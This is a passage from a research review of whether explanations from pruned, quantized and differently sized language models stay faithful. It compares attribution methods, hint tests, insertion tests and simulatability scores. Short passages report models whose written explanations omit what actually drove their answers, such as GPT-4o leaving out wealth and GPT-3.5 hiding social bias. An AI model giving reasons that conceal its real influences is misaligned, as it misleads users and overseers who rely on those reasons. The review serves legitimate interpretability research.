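If the 200 explained questions are typical of BoolQ, lower confidence accounts for less than half of the 0.30 fall in comprehensiveness when one layer is removed from Llama-3. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. For example, a model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. The unpruned Llama-3 has an accuracy of 0.821 on BoolQ and an ECE of 0.060, so its average confidence is between 0.761 and 0.881. With one layer removed, the ECE is 0.059 and the range is 0.761 to 0.879, so average confidence fell by at most 0.12. Most of the fall in comprehensiveness must therefore occur because the pruned model stays more confident than the original does when its top-scored words are removed. Sufficiency also rose, which lower confidence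 would not cause.

The same calculation is less conclusive for Llama-2 with eight layers removed. Its average confidence may have fallen by as much as 0.11, which would account for about two-thirds of the 0.17 drop in comprehensiveness.

The ranking of the two methods gives further evidence, because at each pruning level both explain the same model with the same confidence. On the original Llama-3, LIME beat Kernel SHAP on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Kernel SHAP beat LIME on both when one layer was removed, but LIME was ahead again when two were removed. Someone who chose LIME after testing the original would therefore have used the worse method on the model with one layer removed. It is unclear whether LIME picked the wrong words there or the pruned model reacted oddly to incomplete text. Scores for random attributions at each pruning level would help distinguish these explanations,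 but the study doesn't include them.

Tropeano and colleagues report that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. In their tables, the decline is clear only after heavy pruning. With eight layers removed, LIME's comprehensiveness was lower than the original in 24 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset and higher in 16, and 17 of the falls and 10 of the rises were statistically significant. With 16 layers removed, it was lower in 34 pairs, but sufficiency also fell in 27 of the 40, which would normally count as an improvement. Lower confidence would reduce both measures, so it probably explains part of the overall trend, though it cannot explain the Llama-3 case.

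Stable accuracy can be misleading. Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, was stable under pruning only because the model could not do the task in the first place. It scored 0.494 before pruning and 0.491 at nearly every level afterwards, and a model that called every sentence negative would also score 0.491. Over the same range, LIME's comprehensiveness varied between −0.012 and 0.271.

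Pruning worsened calibration in 22 of 24 cases for the Llama and Mistral models but in only 9 of 16 for Qwen-3, whose calibration often improved on the sentiment tasks. Measuring calibration does not replace testing the explanations. Removing 12 layers from Mistral improved its expected calibration error (ECE) on BoolQ from 0.074 to 0.027 but lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.344 to 0.195 and the model's accuracy from 0.836 to 0.772.

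### Two sizes of Qwen-3

The study's unpruned Qwen-3 models, which come from one family, can also be compared by size, and neither size scored consistently higher. LIME's comprehensiveness was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model on four datasets, higher for the 4-billion-parameter model on three, and tied on one. With Kernel SHAP, each model scored higher on four. The largest gaps were also in opposite directions. On BoolQ, LIME scored 0.603 on the larger model and 0.476 on the smaller one, but on the Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews it scored 0.347 on the larger and 0.437 on the smaller.

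Pruning degraded the smaller model more. Removing eight layers lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on all eight datasets for the 4-billion-parameter model and on five for the larger one. The smaller model also lost more accuracy on several datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy fell by 0.128, compared with 0.004 for the larger model. Two models are too few to establish whether size caused the difference.

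### Which words the methods highlight

After pruning, explanations often highlight much the same words. Tropeano and colleagues compared the 5, 10 and 20 highest-scored tokens before and after pruning. For Mistral on ARC Easy, LIME picked almost the same tokens after one layer was removed, and the overlap shrank as more layers were removed. Across 16 combinations of dataset and attribution method, the overlap declined with pruning in 10 for Mistral and in 12 to 16 for each of the other models.

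The explanations' agreement with human judgments hardly changed. Four annotators each marked the relevant words in eight texts per dataset, and Tropeano and colleagues compared their choices with the words that LIME and Kernel SHAP scored highest. Precision, recall and IoU declined slightly at most. They conclude that pruned models' explanations can remain plausible while becoming less faithful. If so, users who check explanations by reading them would probably not notice the loss of faithfulness.

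But the evidence that plausibility stays stable is thin. Each annotator marked eight texts per dataset, three of which were the same for everyone, so there were only 23 different texts per dataset. The annotators also often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.66 on ARC Easy but only 0.29 to 0.41 on the other seven datasets. With so few texts and such inconsistent markings, a moderate decline in plausibility could easily go undetected.

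### Written explanations after quantization

Compression can directly damage a self-explanation because the model generates it, whereas attribution methods only analyze the model's outputs. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* covers six models, of which only Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B are small. The others have 14, 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters. The paper compares each full-precision model with versions quantized by three techniques. GPTQ quantizes the network layer by layer, choosing rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. AWQ finds the weights that matter most for typical inputs and rescales them so that rounding affects them less. The third technique, from the bitsandbytes software library, keeps unusually large values at 16 bits and rounds the rest.

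The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step before answering or by editing the input so that their answer changed, for example by rewriting a negative film review as a positive one. The researchers judged the quality of the reasoning by how similar it was to human-written explanations and by the errors a separate language model found in it. For the edits, they measured how often the answer changed, how fluent the new text was and how much of the original the model had altered.

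Two tests measured the faithfulness of the reasoning. The hint test adds a cue, such as a suggested answer, to the prompt. An explanation is unfaithful if the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. The second test, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation, and gives a score from −1 to 1. An edited input counted as faithful if the model gave the intended new answer to it.

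Average losses were modest, at up to 4.4% in explanation quality and 3.9% in faithfulness. Among the quality measures for the edited texts, fluency fell most, by 6.3% on average. Changes in a model's accuracy barely correlated with changes in the quality of its reasoning (−0.16 to 0.13). No technique was best overall. GPTQ at 8 bits preserved accuracy best, AWQ preserved explanation quality best, and bitsandbytes at 8 bits preserved faithfulness best.

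The researchers concluded that smaller models lose more faithfulness. The table shows their results averaged over all quantized versions of each model. The hint test and CC-SHAP cover three datasets. The last column comes from a smaller experiment on e-SNLI, in which the models themselves named the important input words. Changes in the hint test and the last column are in percentage points.

| Model | Hint test, full precision | Change in hint test | Change in CC-SHAP | Change for named words |
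|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | −0.6 | −0.01 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | −10.2 | +0.01 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.5% | −0.5 | −0.06 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.2% | −0.7 | −0.05 | −2.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.2% | −5.7 | −0.05 | −4.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 88.3% | −3.0 | −0.17 | −2.5 |

The last column supports their conclusion, since the smallest model in each family lost the most. In the hint test, the smaller Llama also lost more than the larger one, but Qwen2.5-7B lost no more than the 72-billion-parameter model. On CC-SHAP, the larger Llama lost three times as much as the smaller one. So whether small models are more vulnerable depends on the test and the model family.

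One quantized model accounts for much of the average loss in the hint test, which is 3.4 points across all models but would be 1.6 without it. When GPTQ reduced Qwen2.5-14B to 4 bits, its hint-test score on e-SNLI fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, and its scores on the other two datasets fell by about as much. The 8-bit GPTQ version of the same model scored 92.0% on e-SNLI, and the other 4-bit versions scored 91.0% and 93.0%, so neither the bit width nor the technique alone predicts the drop.

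The damaged model's accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 69.5% to 78.5%, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the damage either. Its CC-SHAP score also improved, from 0.819 to 0.895. The two faithfulness tests may disagree because an explanation can fail the hint test only when the hint changes the answer. If hints change a model's answers more often, the model will score worse even if its explanations are no more likely than before to omit a hint that changed the answer. Reporting how often the hint changed the answer would separate these two causes of a worse score.

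Llama3-8B, one of the two small models, also had large losses at 4 bits. On HealthFC, a medical fact-checking dataset, its hint-test score fell from 84.3% to 64.0% with 4-bit bitsandbytes and to 68.0% with 4-bit GPTQ. With 8-bit bitsandbytes, it fell only to 82.3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 2.3 points on the same dataset.

Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the averages. Across all models, 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful in the hint test after quantization, while 4.7% went from unfaithful to faithful. Quantization changed the result for 13% of explanations but lowered the share of faithful ones by less than 4 percentage points.

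A larger quantized model may still be a better choice than a smaller full-precision model that takes up the same memory. The weights of Qwen2.5-32B at 4 bits need about as much memory as those of Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits. In the hint test, the three 4-bit versions of the 32B model averaged 92.7% to 93.5%, compared with 90.3% for the 7B model at full precision. However, the larger model needs more computation for each token, and the collapse of the 14-billion-parameter model shows that larger quantized models don't always have this advantage.

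### People and model judges

In a user study, 48 native English speakers rated self-explanations from three of the Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. The researchers report that quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%, but some individual ratings fell much further. The trustworthiness rating for input edits fell from 3.90 to between 2.69 and 3.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the quantized version, and from 4.30 to between 2.92 and 3.40 for the 72-billion-parameter model. A few quantized versions scored higher than their originals. For example, written reasoning from the 8-bit GPTQ version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.51, compared with 3.41 for the original.

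Each participant rated 15 explanations, giving 720 ratings in total, or about 30 for each combination of model version and explanation type. If the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.26. On that assumption, the small gain for the 32-billion-parameter model could easily be due to chance, but most of the losses for the edited inputs of the other two models are well above 0.26.

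Three language models that rated the same examples did not reproduce the human pattern. People gave the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B a trustworthiness score of 3.47 at full precision and 2.98 after AWQ, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the model judges, gave it 4.93 and 5.00. The judges' ratings of the edited inputs correlated only weakly or negatively with human ratings. For written reasoning, the highest correlations were about 0.5, but none was statistically significant. These correlations compare only 12 versions of the rated models, so even 0.5 could be due to chance, and the study cannot rule out moderate agreement. It does show that a high score from a model judge is not evidence that quantization left an explanation intact.

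The researchers suspect that the judges responded to surface features, such as fluency and length, and missed subtler differences that people noticed. On this evidence, a team with a small model and a small budget would learn more from a few dozen human ratings than from such a judge, even though the judge costs little to run.

### Neurons in quantized models

Quantization might change explanations by changing which parts of a model contribute to its predictions. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) looked for such changes in five models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used integrated gradients to score individual neurons, rather than input words, in the first, middle and last blocks of each network. For each BoolQ question, they selected the neurons that scored above 80% of the highest value in their layer, then counted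 the neurons selected for at least one question.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |

Quantization increased the number of important neurons in the two smaller models and reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral. Singh and Sajjad suggest that small models compensate for less precise neurons by using more of them. However, Llama-2 does not fit this pattern at 4 bits, and five models are too few to establish an effect of size. Which neurons are important can also change even when the total stays similar. In Mistral's first block, the count fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits, while it barely changed in the middle block.

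Quantization changed other measures less. The share of "dead" neurons, which stay close to zero on every input, barely changed. In Phi-2's first block, it was 21.51% at 16 bits and 21.46% at 4 bits. Quantizing Phi-2 to 4 bits reduced the number of neuron pairs with nearly duplicate activity from about 907,000 to 782,000, but quantizing Llama-2 slightly increased it. Singh and Sajjad found no change drastic enough to discourage the use of quantized models.

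Singh and Sajjad's results on confidence matter more for removal tests. Average confidence usually changed little, but in the 4-bit Llama-2 it fell by 13% on a toxic-comment detection test and by 11% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Calibration improved or worsened depending on the model and dataset. A fall in comprehensiveness after quantization could therefore reflect lower confidence, just as it can after pruning. They did not test whether attributions to input words remained faithful.

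*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared LIME's scores before and after 8-bit quantization in image classifiers, which may behave differently from language models. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.987 for DenseNet161 but only 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0.

### What to re-test after compression

Neither accuracy nor the degree of compression reliably predicts how compression affects explanations, so tests need to use the exact version of the model that people will run. Results from the 8-bit version are weak evidence about the 4-bit one, and results with four layers removed are weak evidence about the version with one removed.

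A comparison should start with the answers that the original and compressed models give for each text. Where the answers differ, the explanations should be grouped separately because they explain different answers. The test set should include enough long and difficult texts, since pruning changed BERT's answers most often on those.

For input attributions, it makes sense to rerun at least two methods on the texts where the answers match, along with random scores, and to record the model's confidence before and after words are removed. If the chosen method still beats the alternatives and random scores, it remains usable on the compressed model even if its raw comprehensiveness has fallen. The computing time is manageable for a single model, since Tropeano and colleagues used 6,000 GPU hours for 680 combinations of model version and dataset, or about nine hours each.

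Self-explanations need their own tests, because a pruned or quantized model can keep its accuracy and still write worse reasons for its answers. When researchers repeat a hint test on the compressed model, they should report separately how often the hint changes the answer and how often the explanation then fails to mention the hint. People should also rate a sample of explanations from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

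Tropeano and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and calibration throughout pruning, stopping when they deteriorate and undoing steps that cause damage. The Llama-3 results suggest trying a few more steps before stopping, since removing a second and third layer reversed most of the loss from removing the first.

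## Explanations that models write of their own decisions

Self-explanations are the easiest explanations to get from a small model, because anyone who can chat with the model can ask for its reasons. They are harder to check than input attributions, because they don't score individual words, which could be tested by deleting the high-scoring ones. Studies that tested self-explanations at several model sizes disagree. Three found that explanations improve with size, at least among open models. One found no trend, and another found higher scores for weaker models.

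### The insertion test

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, using a counterfactual test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then insert a random adjective or adverb into the question and ask the model again in a fresh conversation. If the answer changes, the inserted word mattered, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

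In one e-SNLI example, the text described a teacher warning her students about their behavior in a museum. The hypothesis was that she was trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B judged the pair neutral with a probability of nearly 100%. When Siegel and colleagues inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction" with a probability of 97.2%. Its new explanation, that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them exultantly enjoying the trip, passes the test because it contains the inserted word.

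In another example, the premise described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and wrote that he might be sweeping indoors. After Siegel and colleagues changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and wrote that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation fails because it doesn't mention the word "greyish", which changed the answer.

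One explanation passing the check is weak evidence. The explanation in the first example may contain "exultantly" only because it repeats the hypothesis. The check also looks only for the word itself or another form of it, so it misses synonyms and passes explanations that call the word irrelevant. A better test is to compare how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer with how often they mention the words that didn't.

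### Scoring the test

The original score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can score 100% by copying the whole input as its explanation, but the reader then can't tell which words changed the answer.

The correlational counterfactual test (CCT), from earlier work by Siegel and colleagues, removes this loophole. It calculates the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the inserted word and how far the word shifted the model's probabilities. Copying the input no longer helps, because the copy mentions words regardless of their effect. A simpler version, the phi-CCT, records only whether the answer changed. Let *T* be the share of words that mattered which the explanations mention, *F* the share of words that didn't matter which they mention, and *k* the number of words that mattered divided by the number that didn't. Then

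$$\text{phi-CCT}=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T-F)}{\sqrt{(Tk+F)\,\bigl[(1-T)k+(1-F)\bigr]}}$$

The phi-CCT accounts for 92% of the variation in the CCT across models and settings, and it needs no access to a model's probabilities.

Suppose a model's explanations mention 60% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 20% of those that didn't. If half of all insertions change the answer, *k* is 1 and the phi-CCT is 0.4 / √(0.8 × 1.2) ≈ 0.41. But random words rarely change an answer. On ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. At that rate, *k* is about 0.014 and the phi-CCT falls to about 0.12, although the explanations are just as likely to mention each kind of word. Out of 10,000 insertions, they would mention 84 of the 140 words that changed the answer, along with 1,972 that didn't.

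Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another measure, F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on how often insertions matter. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot each length as a point with *F* on the horizontal axis and *T* on the vertical. They then join the outermost points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and measure the area underneath. A score of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. With a single point, the area is (1 + *T* − *F*) / 2, which gives 0.70 in the example no matter how rare the important words are.

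The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of explanations. The table compares the explanations in the example with hypothetical shorter ones, which mention fewer words of both kinds.

| Explanations | *T* | *F* | phi-CCT, 50% of insertions matter | phi-CCT, 1.4% matter | F-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 60% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Brief | 30% | 3% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

When important words are rare, brief explanations tend to score higher on the phi-CCT because they mention fewer irrelevant words. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked it to be concise. A small model and a large one could therefore score differently because one tends to write more.

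F-AUROC is also biased toward models that follow instructions about length. A model that could produce both kinds of explanation in the table on request would score 0.72, higher than with either kind alone. Siegel and colleagues wanted to reward control over the level of detail, but small models are often worse at following instructions, so part of a large model's advantage may have nothing to do with knowing its own reasons.

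### Results for 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested 34 pretrained models and 41 models tuned to follow instructions, from 13 families. They give the range as 500 million to 72 billion parameters, though their list also includes a pair of Qwen1.5 models with 110 billion each. Twenty of the 34 sizes of open model have 10 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers tested each model on 20,000 insertions into the text of each of three datasets, e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, the last of which contains commonsense questions. To avoid nonsensical sentences, they had Qwen2.5-72B rate how natural each altered text was and kept the top 5%.

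Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. Scores on every measure also rose with task accuracy, most consistently for F-AUROC. At the same rate of irrelevant mentions, larger Qwen2.5 models mentioned more of the words that mattered, so longer explanations don't account for the trend. Instruction tuning mostly changed how much the models wrote, without clearly improving the trade-off between relevant and irrelevant mentions.

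The evidence is weakest for the smallest models, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Siegel and colleagues counted such answers as wrong, which put some of these models below random guessing. Formatting failures may therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and faithfulness among the smallest models. The failures also left few usable explanations in some settings, and those that remain may come from unusually easy questions. On ComVE, 1.4% of the 20,000 insertions matter, which gives 280 cases for estimating *T*. If only a tenth of the replies were usable, 28 cases would remain, and the standard error of a 60% mention rate would rise from about 3 percentage points to 9. These problems make the exact scores of the half-billion-parameter models unreliable, but they wouldn't explain why models of 14 or 32 billion parameters outscore those of 7 billion.

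The tasks may also make large models appear to have more access to their own decision process than they do. On a commonsense question, a capable model probably relies on the same evidence as a person would. If it learned in training to write reasons that people find convincing, those reasons will often be the true ones, even if the model has no access to how it decided. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that their results may not carry over to situations where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

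### Asking a model to change its own answer

A self-explanation can also be an edited input, which counts as faithful if it changes the model's answer. In *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy checked such edits by having the same model classify them in a new conversation. In two other tests, they had models list the important words or blank them out. Siegel and colleagues point out that neither test limits the number of words, so a model could do well by selecting all of them.

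In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) adapted the rewriting procedure to study model size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on movie reviews and e-SNLI. The share of edits that changed the model's own label correlated strongly with size (ρ = 0.87). After controlling for dataset, model family and prompt, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. At that rate, edits by a model with 8 billion parameters would change its label about 36 percentage points more often than edits by one with 1 billion.

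Larger models also focused their changes more on words that people considered important. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of each model's changes that fell within evidence marked by human annotators. If a model alters four words of a review and three are in marked passages, the score is 0.75. The score rose with model size (ρ = 0.78). The similarity between the edited and original texts was only weakly related to size, so larger models didn't succeed simply by rewriting more of the text. Heyen and colleagues found no such improvement in agreement with people for LIME, but their models had only 22 to 304 million parameters and did not write the explanations.

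The test partly measures skill at editing, since a model is meant to identify what drove its answer and then write a text that reverses it. A small model might correctly identify "dull" as the word that made a review negative and still fail to write a convincing positive version. A large model might succeed without identifying what drove its answer, because replacing "dull" with "wonderful" would change the label given by almost any competent classifier. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that both abilities are involved, but the rate of successful edits doesn't separate them. One way to separate them would be to have a 70-billion-parameter model write edits for the 1-billion-parameter model to classify. If those edits worked much better than the small model's own, poor editing would explain at least part of its low score.

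The results for different prompts give another reason not to treat agreement with people as evidence of faithfulness. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched the human annotations better, but fewer of them changed the label. Keeping the original classification in the conversation gave the highest rate of label changes in 12 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

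### Predicting behavior from an explanation

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that requires no editing skill from the model.

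They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Outside the moral dilemmas, which they processed separately, the paired cases were real records that differed in at most two features. The model being tested answered and explained one case. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers:

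$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For Qwen3-0.6B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. That is 3.8 points out of a possible 34.3, a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 11%.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% (9.1–13.0) |
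| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% (13.6–17.8) |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% (21.8–26.3) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% (26.7–31.5) |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% (31.6–36.1) |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% (33.5–37.7) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% (15.4–19.5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% (34.3–39.0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% (31.1–36.4) |
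| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% (32.6–37.4) |

In Qwen3, the score rose with each increase in model size. Mayne and colleagues also describe an upward trend in Gemma 3, but all of that increase came between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Proprietary models showed no clear trend. The GPT-5 models scored 33% to 35%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34%) scored higher than the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 (28%). Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of all 18 models, though its interval overlaps with those of several others.

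Explanations from small models also misled the predictors more often. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened 15.1% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 7.4% for the largest Qwen3 model and 6.2% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

Some of the low scores may come from inconsistent answers rather than poor explanations. If a model would give a different answer on another run, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limits NSG to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. They did not estimate the limit for the smallest models, where it could well be lower.

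It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell only from 34.2% to 31.2% for the three strongest Qwen3 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the three strongest Gemma 3 models. By this measure, the other models' explanations were about 90% to 95% as useful as the models' own. The remaining advantage is statistically significant, so the models seem to contribute some information about themselves. But most of the gain apparently comes from pointing out which features of a case are likely to matter, and larger models may simply be better at that.

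Explanations also reduce the predictors' tendency to predict that an answer will change when it doesn't. They lowered Qwen3-32B's rate of this mistake from 38.8% to 20.4% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same. The two strongest predictors made fewer such mistakes even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for the other three.

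### A study that found no trend

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran several tests on the same 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. The models included Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion), Mistral 7B and GPT-2. They saw no trend with size from 7 to 40 billion parameters, but could not rule one out.

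Their results depend a lot on the test. The table gives their figures for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, averaged over the five tasks. The first test inserts words. The second, CC-SHAP, compares input contributions, and the quantization study also used it.

| Chat models | Passed the insertion test | CC-SHAP (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B → 13B | 64% → 60% | 0.06 → 0.14 |
| Falcon, 7B → 40B | 49% → 32% | 0.17 → 0.13 |

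The larger Llama 2 model did slightly worse on the insertion test but better on CC-SHAP in all five tasks. Falcon's drop on the insertion test is too large to be due to chance, but it may not mean that the larger model explains itself worse. As in the hint test, an explanation can fail only if the answer changes, and Falcon 40B's answers may have changed more often.

The problem is clearest in GPT-2, which passed the insertion test on 91% of examples in one task and 89% in another. On a hint test like the one used on quantized models, it passed 99% to 100% of the time on every task. It passed these tests because it barely reacts to changes in its input. For the same reason, it mostly scored at or near 0% on tests that tampered with its written reasoning. A small model that ignores its input can therefore score near 100% or near 0% for faithfulness, depending on the test. The phi-CCT and F-AUROC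 avoid this problem because they also count how often explanations mention words that made no difference.

Most of these models also did poorly on the tasks. On e-SNLI, where guessing gives 33%, only two of the 11 scored above 41%. A model that is close to guessing may have no consistent reasons for its answers that an explanation could describe.

Parcalabescu and Frank further argue that none of these tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs or its use of the input, so they can show that an explanation is consistent with the answer, which faithfulness requires, but not that the same internal process produced both. The objection applies equally to the insertion, editing and prediction tests. It matters less for predicting what the model will do in similar cases than for finding hidden reasons for its decisions.

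### A study that favored weaker models

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested concepts rather than single words. GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question, such as a person's job or income, and wrote versions of the question with one concept removed or changed. The model being tested answered each version 50 times. For each concept, the researchers measured how much the answers shifted and how often the explanations cited the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, with a maximum of 1.

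Matton and colleagues concluded that smaller, less capable models gave more faithful explanations. On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, Llama 3.1 8B, the only model with a published parameter count, scored 0.81 for faithfulness, GPT-3.5 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30.

The estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The 90% interval is 0.49 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, and the gap between the two models is about one standard error. The three main models stayed in the same order when the researchers used fewer questions, but they drew these smaller samples from the same 30 questions.

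The individual answers suggest a cause other than size. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, explaining that the description was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the details about the men's wealth, it often chose the one who had asked for help. Its explanations never mentioned wealth, even though wealth affected its answers more than any other concept did. Matton and colleagues attribute this pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. The pattern was more common in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, whose explanations more often hid social bias.

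A high score doesn't mean that a small model's explanations disclosed such influences either. The explanations of Llama 3.1 8B also tended to leave out people's identities, regardless of how much they affected the answer. Its score was high partly because its explanations rarely mentioned background details, such as time and place, that had little effect on the answer.

### Test, task or size range?

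Differences between the tests explain at least some of the conflict. In Parcalabescu and Frank's results for Llama 2, two tests gave opposite trends on the same models and tasks, so the choice of tasks or range of model sizes can't explain the disagreement. Scores on the tests that showed improvement with size also depend on other abilities that tend to grow with size, such as controlling the length of an explanation, editing text or picking out the relevant features of a case.

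The results also depend on the task. Five of Matton and colleagues' 30 bias questions had a clear factual answer, such as which of two people had stayed in the car. On these, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 0.95, so the weaker model's apparent advantage disappeared. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases. Training encourages models to sound impartial about social and moral questions, so the reasons they give are more likely to differ from the real ones.

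Differences in the range of model sizes tested only partly explain why the studies disagree. Mayne and colleagues' data would show almost no trend in Gemma 3 without the 1-billion-parameter model, and a study that started at 7 billion, like Parcalabescu and Frank's, would miss such a change. However, Siegel and colleagues found improvement with size within every family, including those whose smallest model has 6 or 7 billion parameters, such as Yi, OLMo 2 and Mistral.

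### Is there a capability threshold?

Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly but that size stops mattering once a model passes a modest level of capability. Gemma 3 fits this pattern well, as its NSG doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then stayed level up to 27 billion. Qwen3 fits less well, because its NSG rose by about 5 points with each doubling of parameter count up to 14 billion and then leveled off. If there is a threshold, it differs between model families. At 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 scored 36.5% and Qwen3 scored 24.2%.

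The other studies don't confirm that improvement stops as models grow. Siegel and colleagues' scores kept rising with size, and Kalyvas and colleagues fitted a constant gain per doubling in size, which cannot reveal a plateau. Scores on their test must eventually level off, because no model can change its own label more than 100% of the time. A plateau may therefore reflect the limits of a particular test rather than the limits of the models' knowledge of themselves.

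Passing a threshold on average also doesn't make a model's explanations safe to rely on for every task. All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen3 models had negative scores on the moral dilemmas, which means that the predictors did better without the models' explanations. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored −30.4%. A developer who chose Gemma 3 4B for its high overall score would get explanations that help users, on average, predict its medical or financial judgments but mislead them about its moral ones.

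## Written reasoning and model size

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. Researchers test whether the answer depends on this text, so that changing the text would change the answer, and whether the text discloses what influenced the answer. The counterfactual tests on short explanations mostly check disclosure, while much of the work on longer reasoning has checked dependence.

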